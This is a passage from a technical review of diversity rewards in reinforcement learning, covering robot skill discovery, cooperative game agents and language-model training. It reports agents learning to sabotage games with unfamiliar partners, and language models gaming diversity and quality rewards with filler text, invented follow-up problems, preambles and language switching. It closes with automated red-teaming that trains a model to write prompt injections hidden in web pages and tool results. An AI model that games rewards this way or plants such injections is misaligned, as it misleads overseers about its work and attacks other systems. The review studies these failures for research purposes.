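Here s_0 and s_T are the first and last states of the episode. The dot product is large when the path from φ(s_0) to φ(s_T) is long and points along z. Without the constraint, φ could scale up its outputs without limit, so the reward would grow while the robot stood still. The constraint stops φ from putting two states further apart than they are, so the robot has to change its state to get more reward. If the robot in the example starts midway between its two spots and z is +1 or −1, it can get a reward of at most 0.003 by moving 3 millimetres and 3 by moving 3 metres.

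The robot receives this reward at each step as (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when the step rewards are added up, so walking in circles earns nothing.

Park and colleagues tested LSD on a point that could move up to one unit along each axis per step. They trained LSD in episodes of 10 steps, then gave it 100 steps to reach a random goal without further training. When goals lay within 10 units along each axis, LSD reached all of them and DIAYN reached 41%. Within 80 units, LSD reached 92% and DIAYN 5%. A version of DIAYN whose policy did not receive the point's position as input reached every nearby goal but only 15% in the larger area. Some of LSD's advantage comes from learning directions, which it can follow from anywhere, while DIAYN's skills lead to particular places. On Ant and Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, LSD also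 covered more of the floor than every other method tested, including those with hand-picked inputs.

LSD can still reward a set of identical skills if each skill's code has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, which is a common choice. With four skills, a robot that always travels 10 units in the same direction can earn 5 whichever skill is running, because φ can point equally towards all four codes. Park and colleagues replaced the zeros with −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of skills, so that the codes add up to zero and identical behaviour earns nothing on average across the skills.

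### What the choice of distance favours

LSD puts the robot's readings on comparable scales, then measures the straight-line distance between states. Ant can change its position on the floor far more than its joint angles, so nearly all its continuous skills were ways of travelling. The learned φ barely correlated with the leg angles, so the skills would not have suited someone who wanted new gaits.

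Straight-line distance also makes little sense for camera images, where a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore measured distance in time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. METRA keeps LSD's reward but changes the constraint to

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of states s and s′ one step apart.

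METRA had better coverage than 11 earlier methods on most of the five simulated robots and tasks tested. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot or a humanoid in various directions from camera images alone. Methods that reward new or unpredictable states failed to cover the floor even with Ant's exact readings as input, because the robot could keep trying new combinations of joint angles instead.

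For the walking robots, though, coverage meant the area of floor the robot reached, which a reward for long journeys should increase. The researchers also coloured the floor in the camera-based worlds so that images would reveal the robot's location. METRA did well on later tasks too, but many of those involved reaching a place.

Measuring distance in time should help with the noisy televisions of the previous section. If any picture can follow any other, no two pictures are more than one step apart, so watching static adds very little distance. But an agent would still earn reward for climbing the useless third dimension in the maze of Bastankhah and colleagues, because climbing ten levels takes ten steps. It would also earn reward for filling a file with nonsense, if that took many steps to do and to undo.

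Some important changes also take little time. Breaking a mug takes one step and is irreversible, but METRA measures distance in whichever direction is shorter, so it counts the broken mug as one step away. Park and colleagues warn that this may be too restrictive in worlds with many one-way changes. They also say that the metric determines which behaviours a limited set of skills will include first. The metric therefore partly acts as a reward function, even though the method has no task reward.

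### Partners with different conventions

In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself and tends to settle on an arbitrary convention. In *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, an agent might expect its partner to bring onions from the right and fail when a person brings them from the left. Practice with varied partners should help, so researchers need a way to produce them.

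One approach rewards policies for taking different actions in the same state. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) note in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that this reward is easy to game. Two pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but walk different routes will score as entirely different. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at different moments instead of learning new ways to walk.

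Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, proposed testing whether policies can work together. Pairing agents from different teams is called cross-play. If π is a new policy and π* an existing one, the simplest version of the reward is

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*),

where J is the average score of a pair and α sets how much good cross-play costs. A cook who merely takes another route still works well with the old partner and gains nothing.

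Sarkar and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a game in which two players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many combinations of choices lead to outcome S, and only one leads to outcome G. Rewarding different actions typically produced several versions of S, all compatible with each other. With α = 1, a second version of S earns nothing after the deduction, and training reliably found G.

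Charakorn and colleagues proved that incompatible policies are not similar. But two policies can be incompatible because they use different conventions or because one of them stops cooperating with unfamiliar partners, and they receive the reward in either case.

### Sabotage in Hanabi

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints and try to play cards in order, for a score of up to 25. They lose a life when they play a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends with a score of 0 if they lose all three lives.

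Cui and colleagues trained new agents to differ from each of four existing ones. They paired the new agent with the existing one in 25% of training games and reversed the sign of its reward in those games. The new agents scored about 23.9 with copies of themselves and almost exactly 0 with the agents they had to differ from, which is nearly the best possible result under this reward.

The researchers found several signs that the agents were sabotaging games with strangers. The new agents scored close to 0 with almost every other partner, including ones they had never met. They also played cards that the hints had shown to be unplayable. They caused 2.67 of the three lives lost per game, whereas two players who were merely incompatible would each cause about half. Agents from separate training runs with the same target could rarely play with one another, so the target's conventions had not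 determined theirs.

The remedy, called ADVERSITY, prevents the agent from inferring which partner it has from the game so far. At every step, the program randomly picks the partner again. It then generates hidden cards consistent with what the agent has seen and with that partner having made all the earlier moves, and computes the training reward from this imagined situation. The same history can therefore lead to a normal reward or a reversed one.

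| Agent to differ from | Sabotages per game, simple reward | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY | Score between separate runs, simple reward | Score between separate runs, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | 2.17 | 0.05 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| OBL | 2.04 | 0.09 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

A rate below 0.1 is normal, since ordinary agents playing with copies of themselves make about 0.06 such moves per game through mistakes and risky bets. But the count can miss sabotage. The agent trained against Color Bot often played cards without any hint about them, which is a bad move but doesn't meet the strict definition. ADVERSITY also takes a lot of computing power, and it depends on hidden information that the program can reinterpret.

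### Handshakes

Both players in *Overcooked* see everything, but Sarkar and colleagues describe how an agent can still use a "handshake" to test whether its partner is a copy of itself. The agent puts a plate in an odd place. A copy picks the plate up, and the two go on to cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is a stranger, and the agent ruins the game. The handshake barely lowers the score in self-play, and two teams that ruin each other's games this way may otherwise cook in the same way.

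Mixed-play is a remedy for this sabotage. It starts a game with actions drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches to self-play at a random moment without notice and rewards the agent for playing well from then on. The agent can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that its partner is a stranger, so it risks losing reward if it sabotages the game. The full method, CoMeDi, adds the mixed-play score to the objective with a weight β.

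They tested β in a game where two players stand on a line of five places and score by landing on the same place. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

| Weight on mixed-play | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

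The lowest cross-play score, which the diversity term treats as best, occurred with sabotage. Giving the protection against sabotage a weight of 0.5 produced a perfect self-play score without sabotage. At a weight of 1, the new agent played exactly like the first one in 24% of games, so too much protection made the agents more alike again.

### Sabotage without recognising the partner

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that hiding the partner's identity cannot solve the problem in general. In one of their games, each player makes a single move, and both receive the score shown:

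| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two obvious conventions are to play A with C and to play B with E. Each scores 1 in self-play, and mixing them scores 0. But if the first team switches from C to D, its self-play score falls by only 0.1, while one of the cross-play scores falls by 1. D is worse than C whatever the partner does, so the switch is sabotage, even though there is no earlier move by which an agent could recognise its partner.

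The switch is worthwhile whenever the weight on cross-play is above 0.1. A smaller weight would prevent it here, but the threshold differs between games. If A paired with D also scored 1, any positive weight would make sabotage worthwhile.

Lauffer and colleagues require every policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner, which excludes D. Their algorithm trains each agent with a partner called a manipulator. The agent learns to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to steer the agent towards a convention different from the other agents'. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

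The requirement alone would still permit a handshake, because an agent whose partner always picks up the plate loses nothing by being ready to ruin the game for a partner who doesn't. In practice, the agents also play some training games with the partners they will meet in cross-play and earn a small reward for doing well, which discourages this.

In a small *Overcooked* kitchen, agents trained with a plain cross-play penalty scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, while CoMeDi's agents scored 220 and 2. Videos showed agents trained with both methods standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners could not finish a dish. Agents trained with the new method scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. In a coin-collecting game, the new method did produce different conventions. Each team preferred its own colour, but when members of different teams met, they adapted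 and still earned some reward.

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the small kitchen has very little genuine diversity to find, but their own results complicate this. In the same kitchen, a related version of their method found a partner that reduced an ordinary self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise when the agent expected it to walk clockwise. Walking anticlockwise is reasonable, so a cross-play score near 0 doesn't prove sabotage. The researchers needed the videos to tell sabotage from a reasonable but incompatible way of playing. The new agents' perfect cross-play may also come partly from practising together.

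The method is not guaranteed to find policies that meet its requirement, and it took about three times as long to train as the plain cross-play penalty. According to Lauffer and colleagues, two other projects from 2025 also encountered sabotage. One mixed situations from self-play and cross-play, much as CoMeDi does, and the other limited the adversary to partners that a generative model could produce.

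### When varied partners help

Despite these problems, practice with varied partners can improve cooperation. Charakorn and colleagues found that training with their sets of incompatible partners made agents more robust in a version of *Overcooked* with several recipes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that training with diverse teammates helped an agent play *Hanabi* with unfamiliar AI partners.

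Sarkar and colleagues tested four agents with 25 people in an *Overcooked* kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way. The agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for one trained on conventions from the plain cross-play penalty, 2.24 for one trained on partners with different actions, and 2.08 for one trained by self-play alone. People paired with an expert human player averaged 3.25.

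This success is consistent with the sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues later saw. The agent in the user study was not one of the practice partners, but it learned partly by imitating them. It imitated only games they played with copies of themselves, in which they had no reason to sabotage anything, so its training data did not include their behavior with strangers.

The people in the study varied less than the eight conventions CoMeDi had produced. Twenty of the 25 most often followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, while three most often followed the eighth and two the third. Three of the eight conventions matched almost none of the behavior that the researchers could assign to a particular convention. But no one stuck to a single convention throughout, so an agent that knew only the most common one would still have faced unfamiliar moves.

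## Training language models to give varied answers

A language model can earn a diversity reward just by writing different text, whereas robots and game-playing agents have to act differently. In the experiments below, a model gives several responses to the same prompt, and the reward for each depends partly on how much the responses differ. The rest of the reward comes either from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score whole responses, or from an automatic check of the final answer, which leaves most of the text free to vary.

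### Filler after the correct answer

Chen and colleagues trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Their method, DQO, adds a diversity term to the reward, which is the logarithm of the determinant described earlier, computed on four answers to the same problem. At first, the task reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it gives the correct final answer, that a girl has 110 coins, and then starts on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. Like the padding in the earlier examples, the extra text changes the answer's embedding without affecting the task reward.

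The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that unrelated filler would shrink the term. The model switched to related filler. For example, after correctly adding up the hours a man spends on lunch and breaks, it invented and solved a second problem about how long he walks his dog.

According to Chen and colleagues, the hack disappeared when they replaced the automatic check with a reward model, which scores the whole response. They acknowledge that this limits DQO on reasoning tasks, where designers usually rely on automatic checks. A reward model can reward a wrong answer that reads well, while an automatic check gives it nothing.

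A reward model also fails to preserve quality if the diversity term is strong enough. Adding 0.1 instead of the usual 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix widens the gap in the diversity term between four identical answers and four perpendicular ones from 1.16 to 5.88, so diversity counts about five times as much. When the researchers tried this on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96%, but the average reward-model score of a single answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

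In a small study at the normal setting, participants compared DQO's answers with those of a model trained without the diversity term. They rated DQO's answers as more varied on 17 of 18 prompts and gave the remaining prompt exactly 0.5, which means no preference. GPT-4o-mini, which judged diversity in the main experiments, gave a similar average. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the correlation in the published figures is only about 0.41.

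### Recommending a city

Chen and colleagues also asked models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. They compared training on the task reward alone with training that added either the mean pairwise distance or the determinant to that reward, and sampled 100 answers from each model. The last column gives the chance that two answers drawn from these frequencies name different cities.

| Diversity term | Cities recommended | Chance of two different cities |
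|---|---|---|
| None | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
| Mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 62% |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 71% |

With pairwise distance, two cities account for 85 of the 100 answers. This fits the earlier calculation that two well-separated clusters can maximise the mean distance. The determinant did better, but three cities still account for 86 answers, and most of its improvement over the first model came from having any diversity term at all. The test is useful because anyone can count cities without an embedding model, and giving a new reason to visit Tokyo doesn't raise the count.

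### MoDA's quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. The role instructions are only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The model answers each prompt once in each role, and the six answers form one group for GRPO. Users who want a single reliable answer can leave the role out.

The reward for each answer is

λ_q × quality + λ_d × gate × distance + penalties.

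The gate is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the researchers had the original model answer each prompt five times and scored the answers with a reward model. The threshold is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. An answer that scores 3 earns no diversity reward, however unusual it is, but one that scores 4 passes even though it is worse than the original model's average of 5. So the gate excludes very bad answers but allows some loss of quality.

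The distance is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five answers, so near-duplicates earn almost nothing. The penalties apply to answers that are longer than 512 tokens, are in the wrong language, or have faulty formatting, including mentions of the role.

The weights strongly favour diversity, with λ_d at 100 and λ_q at 1. Reducing an answer's similarity to its nearest neighbour from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 5 to its reward. The quality term levels off as the score rises, and above the threshold it can apparently add at most 0.5. Once an answer has passed the gate, the model can therefore gain far more reward by making it different than by making it better. Only the penalties and the gate discourage superficial changes.

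### What happens without the gate

The researchers trained several reduced versions of MoDA on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with and without roles, and the mean cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
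| No training, roles in the prompt only | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Full MoDA, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With the diversity reward alone, the answers became almost perpendicular to each other and accuracy with roles fell to 10.7%. Adding a quality reward did not prevent the collapse when the diversity weight was 10 or 100. Full MoDA kept its accuracy even with a weight of 100. This comparison is good evidence for the gate, because in a weighted sum a high diversity reward can offset a low quality reward.

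The roles seem to matter less than the gate. A version that gave all six answers the same role reached an embedding diversity of 0.239 and an accuracy of 69.9%, close to the full method's results.

MoDA's diversity in this comparison is also much lower than the 0.482 in the paper's main results, probably because the main model trained for four passes through the data and the reduced versions for two. Yet the paper reports the same accuracy without roles, 73.2%, in both places. The ablations therefore don't show how accurate the more diverse model is when it uses roles.

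### How good MoDA's varied answers are

Qwen3-8B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, which the paper calls thinking. With thinking off, embedding diversity on NoveltyBench, which counts functionally different answers, rose from 0.224 to 0.470, and the quality score from 4.58 to 5.47. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", MoDA produced 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model.

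With thinking, the diversity scores rose much further, but the quality scores fell.

| Test | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat (open-ended prompts) | 0.136 | 0.909 | not scored | not scored |
| NoveltyBench (creative prompts) | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench (explanations of data) | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
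| PreScience (ideas for future papers) | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

The paper lists a quality of 76.8% for Infinite-Chat, up from 75.8%, but this is the model's accuracy on the seven standard benchmarks without roles. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers whose diversity rose to 0.909.

The mean distance of 0.909 gives reason to doubt those answers. It corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.09, which is lower than the similarity of about 0.11 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to unrelated prompts. The comparison is rough because the embedding models may differ, but answers to the same question should normally be more similar than answers to unrelated ones. The distance score is also much closer to that of the collapsed diversity-only model than to MoDA's score without thinking.

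The NoveltyBench result also suggests that individual answers became considerably worse. The benchmark's quality score fell by 31%, even though it gives more credit to a set with several distinct good answers than to one with a single good answer repeated. If the individual answers had stayed as good, more diversity should have raised the score.

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses three diversity metrics, all of which depend on sentence embeddings. MoDA's reward is a distance between embeddings, and the first metric is the average of such distances. The second is the Vendi score of the embeddings. The third comes from a small classifier that takes embeddings as input, although it was trained on labels based on whether each answer logically implied the other. If filler changes the embeddings, it could raise all three metrics.

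Embedding diversity and the classifier's score don't always rise together, though. When the researchers trained another open model, GLM-4-9B, embedding diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.408 to 0.521, but the classifier's score fell from 0.544 to 0.502 and quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70.

Part of that fall came from needless preambles, such as "As a model", that GLM-4-9B had learned to put at the start of its answers. The paper attributes this to the reward model, which gives higher scores to long answers, so the preambles were a hack of the quality score and not of the diversity score. Removing them raised quality from 2.74 to 3.30, which recovered about 40% of the loss, so something else must have made the answers worse too. GLM-4-9B also switched languages so often that the researchers raised the weight of the language penalty at least a hundredfold.

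The paper's other main claim is that MoDA makes the model more capable in general. For Qwen3-8B without thinking, average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday inference, account for 8.7 of those points. The original model scored only 22.2% on TruthfulQA without thinking, but 64.9% with thinking. So MoDA may mostly have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

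The printed examples are mixed. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times, while MoDA's roles named six different books (though four of the titles contain "night"). When asked for Black's reply to a chess opening, one role gave a move for White, so its answer differed from the others because it was wrong. Two other roles gave nearly identical answers. For a cocktail made with rum, one role gave a mojito recipe, which someone planning a party might prefer to other roles' drinks, such as the "Phantom of the Caribbean" with its story about a ghost ship.

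### Learning which answers are equivalent

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses a classifier instead of embedding distance to determine whether two answers are equivalent. Its method, DARLING, gives each answer a diversity score equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four answers contain the same joke and the other two are unique, the first two score 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING then multiplies this score by the quality reward. In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality reward of 0, so it gets no credit for being different.

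The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on ordinary user prompts and counted how many of its ten answers to each NoveltyBench prompt were distinct. The original model averaged 5.28 distinct answers, ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.08, and DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also won 55.2% of comparisons against a reference model's answers on a general benchmark, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. But DARLING's classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same 1,000 human labels, so both may make the same mistakes, and a model that exploited those mistakes to earn reward might well score highly on NoveltyBench too.

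DARLING's answers to simple questions give some grounds for this worry. In one prompt, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, a larger Llama model named three different shops in four answers, but justified each at length. The paper describes the two answers naming the same shop as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, though a user who wanted only a name would probably disagree.

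In another example, the model had to pick a number between 1 and 100. The original model chose 53 four times. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three answers it added that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, though it had no way to run one. Both the numbers and the explanations became more varied, but the second 53 differed from the first only in its explanation.

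The researchers also tested a cruder diversity score, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. In mathematics, the model often gamed this score by writing in another language or reflecting on the problem after solving it. In the published example, the model gives its final answer and then adds sections on what it found difficult, what it learned, and how hard it rates the problem. Training with this score gave an average accuracy of 22.5% on four competitions, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a diversity reward and 26.9% for DARLING.

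On NoveltyBench, the model rewarded for new four-word sequences gave 3.59 distinct answers and DARLING gave 5.49, with similar quality scores. Rewarding new wording therefore produced some new content, but less than rewarding differences that the classifier recognised.

For open-ended prompts, DARLING omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because the division enlarges small differences when the answers have nearly equal rewards. Omitting it stops tiny or noisy differences from counting as much as large ones, though it doesn't identify which differences matter. When the division was restored, the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.49 to 3.35.

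### Rewarding variety only in correct answers

DIVER, the method from Hu and colleagues, gives a capped diversity bonus only to correct answers. For mathematics, the researchers tried two measures of diversity, one based on shared word sequences and the other the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. Rearranged equations like those that Lee and colleagues tested could probably inflate both measures.

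When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers grew longer and accuracy dropped severely. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the version that gave the bonus just to correct answers avoided both problems. The extra length was therefore a symptom, and removing it still left the model with an incentive to produce varied answers rather than correct ones.

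The researchers also tested whether varied solutions were useful. They sorted the model's attempts into more and less varied groups and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the more varied attempts scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. The researchers selected for variety in attempts the model had already made, so the model could not have faked it for a reward.

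In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) compare each attempt with a fixed standard instead of with the other attempts. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to logic puzzles and kept a frozen copy as the standard. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on puzzles, and gave correct attempts a bonus if the frozen copy assigned their reasoning a low probability.

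The bonus was meant to preserve useful habits that ordinary reinforcement learning removed. The researchers used a classifier to label passages of the model's reasoning on hard mathematics problems, which the puzzle training did not include. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the average number of passages proposing a hypothesis fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per attempt, and the number abandoning a line of reasoning fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The novelty bonus brought both closer to their earlier levels. Judging by these labels, the bonus changed how the model reasoned and not just its choice of words.

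This bonus rewards novelty rather than diversity. If every attempt used the same unusual method, all of them would earn it, whereas DIVER would give little or no bonus because the attempts would resemble each other. A text may also be unlikely only because it contains odd words or another language. Restricting the bonus to correct attempts doesn't rule this out, because a solution can contain strange filler and still be correct.

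### Examples, ablations and hack rates

Much of the evidence for specific hacks consists of single examples. Chen and colleagues print one answer with unrelated filler and one with related filler. The DARLING paper prints one set of reflections and says that such hacking happened often. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that language switching sometimes reduced quality, but not by how much. These examples show that training can produce a hack, but not what share of answers contain it.

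The ablations are stronger evidence about the effects of a reward, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the results. MoDA's accuracy collapsed to 10.7% without the gate, and DIVER's answers grew longer when wrong ones could earn the bonus. But MoDA's accuracy figure doesn't show what the model wrote, which could have been nonsense, text in other languages, or sensible answers to different questions.

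GLM-4-9B's preambles are the only case here in which researchers identified a trick and then measured its effect by removing it, but they did not report how many answers contained a preamble. The papers on DQO, MoDA and DARLING don't give a rate for any of the hacks they describe.

Some of these rates would be easy to measure. In the school mathematics experiment, a short program could count how many responses continue past the final answer at each stage of training. To show that the diversity reward was responsible, the researchers would need the same count for a model trained without it, since language models sometimes ramble anyway.

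### Success within several attempts

Mathematics offers a way to test for useful variety without any similarity measure. Researchers let a model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. They call the share of solved problems pass@k. If a model makes n attempts, of which c are correct, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one is

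1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The DARLING researchers made 256 attempts per problem and used this formula for values of k up to 128.

Suppose two models each answer half of their attempts correctly. The first always solves one half of the problems and never the other half, so its pass@10 (the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts) is 50%. The second has an even chance of solving every problem on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. Rewording answers can't produce this difference, because a reworded wrong answer is still wrong and a second correct answer to the same problem doesn't raise the score.

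Chen and colleagues found that training can make a model's wording more varied while reducing pass@10, the share of problems it solves at least once in ten attempts. One of the methods they compared with DQO rewards correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability. On school mathematics, this method raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 32% to 86% but reduced pass@10 from 87.9% to 80.4%. DQO raised the share of distinct sequences only to 42%, but its pass@10 was 91.2%.

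All four methods in the table below made models more likely to succeed within several attempts. The baseline is the same kind of training without the diversity reward, except for DIVER, whose baseline is a method that encourages randomness in word choice.

| Method | How it measures difference | Test and number of attempts | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | Determinant of embedding similarities | School mathematics, 10 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
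| DARLING | Classifier of equivalent solutions | Four mathematics competitions, 128 | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| DIVER | Shared word sequences or formulas | AIME 2025 competition, 32 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Frozen-reference bonus | Probability under the frozen copy | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 | 29.0% | 36.0% |

Some of these gains rest on very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so DIVER's lead is two problems, which could be chance. A difference of seven on OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100, could be chance too. DARLING's result on OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, is more convincing. For the smaller of its two models, pass@128 was 71.1% before training, 70.4% after ordinary GRPO and 74.4% after DARLING. Ordinary GRPO had made the model much better at solving problems in a single attempt but slightly worse at finding a solution in 128 attempts.

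Pass@k can rise without any increase in variety, because it also rises when each attempt becomes more reliable. Maniparambil and colleagues report that their bonus helped much more with 32 attempts than with one, and conclude that it extended the range of problems the model could solve. But if the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 28% to 48%. A model could achieve this by making slightly fewer mistakes with the same method.

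Guessing can raise pass@k too, especially when there are few possible answers. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the original GLM-4-9B was right 74.5% of the time in one attempt and 97.1% within five. After MoDA training, it scored 81.2% and 95.3%. The original model did better over five attempts, but random guessing would have reached 96.9%.

Allowing many attempts creates the same problem even when answers are harder to guess. Hu and colleagues report that DIVER solved 86.7% of the problems in AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with that many attempts. It would solve only about 3% with 32 attempts, so results with 32 attempts are more informative.

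Pass@k also gives no credit for different ways of reaching the same answer. A model that solves every problem by algebra scores 100%, and learning geometry would not raise its score. Stories and recommendations usually have no correct answer to check. Researchers can count distinct items that a model names, such as cities or shades of blue, but they need people or another model to classify story plots as the same or different.

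## Training models to make each prompt or search query differ from the last

In the experiments above, a model wrote several answers to a prompt independently. An agent that makes attempts one after another can read its earlier attempts, so designers can reward it for making each new one different. Researchers have done this with models that write test prompts for other models and with agents that write search queries.

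### A reward for new test prompts

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, used such a reward in red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In training their prompt-writing model made five attempts at each goal, and each attempt after the first earned a diversity reward of

1 − the highest cosine similarity to any earlier attempt.

This is the basic similarity penalty in the form of a bonus. Each new attempt has more previous attempts to resemble, so the researchers rescaled the reward. They subtracted the training batch's average, divided by the standard deviation plus 0.1, and passed the result through a curve that runs from 0 to 1, so that an attempt of average novelty scores 0.5. The total reward multiplies this score by a score for success and a score for length. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the scores was the best way to keep the model from giving up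 on any one of these aims.

### Padding and the length penalty

The model could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to a prompt, so Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty. They also preferred short prompts because real users are more likely to come up with them. The length score is about 1 for prompts up to a length of 100, 0.75 at 150, and about 0.5 at 200 and above.

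Padding a short prompt to a length of 200 therefore halves its reward, so the model gains only if the padding more than doubles the diversity score. A prompt of average novelty starts with a diversity score of 0.5 and cannot score above 1, so padding it gains almost nothing at best. Padding can still raise the reward for a prompt that closely resembles an earlier one. If filler raises its diversity score from 0.2 to 0.5, the product of the two scores rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Filler adds almost no penalty if the prompt stays under 100 or is already past 200. Beutel and colleagues don't say how often the model padded its prompts before or after they added the penalty.

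### Removing the topic from an embedding

To make the reward depend on style alone, Beutel and colleagues found the subspace spanned by the embeddings of example prompts for all the goals in each training batch. They subtracted the part of each new prompt's embedding that lay in that subspace and computed similarity on the remainder.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers and the goals in the batch span the first two. The model's first attempt is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), and it has two options for the second:

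- (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), a new topic in the same style
- (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), the same topic in a new style

When whole embeddings are compared, the new topic has a similarity of 0.36 to the first attempt and the new style has 0.64, so the new topic gets a higher reward. After the subtraction, only the last two numbers count, so the new topic has a similarity of 1 and gets no reward, while the new style has a similarity of 0 and gets the full reward.

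The subtraction does not prevent padding and may increase the reward for it. Filler unrelated to the batch's topics stays in the remainder and makes up a larger share of it than of the whole embedding. Because the example prompts have their own style, the subtraction also removes some of that style along with the topic.

The table gives the results for instructions hidden in web pages and tool results. Each trained version had three runs.

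| Training | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Single attempts, no diversity reward | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Diversity reward on whole embeddings | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Diversity reward on style only | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

The gain in style diversity from removing the topic could be chance, because the error ranges overlap. The ranges for the fall in success only just touch, so the evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the prompts had to draw out unsafe replies, and this makes a real gain in style diversity more likely. In that task, style diversity rose from 0.38 ± 0.14 to 0.48 ± 0.04 and success fell from 0.86 ± 0.09 to 0.79 ± 0.13.

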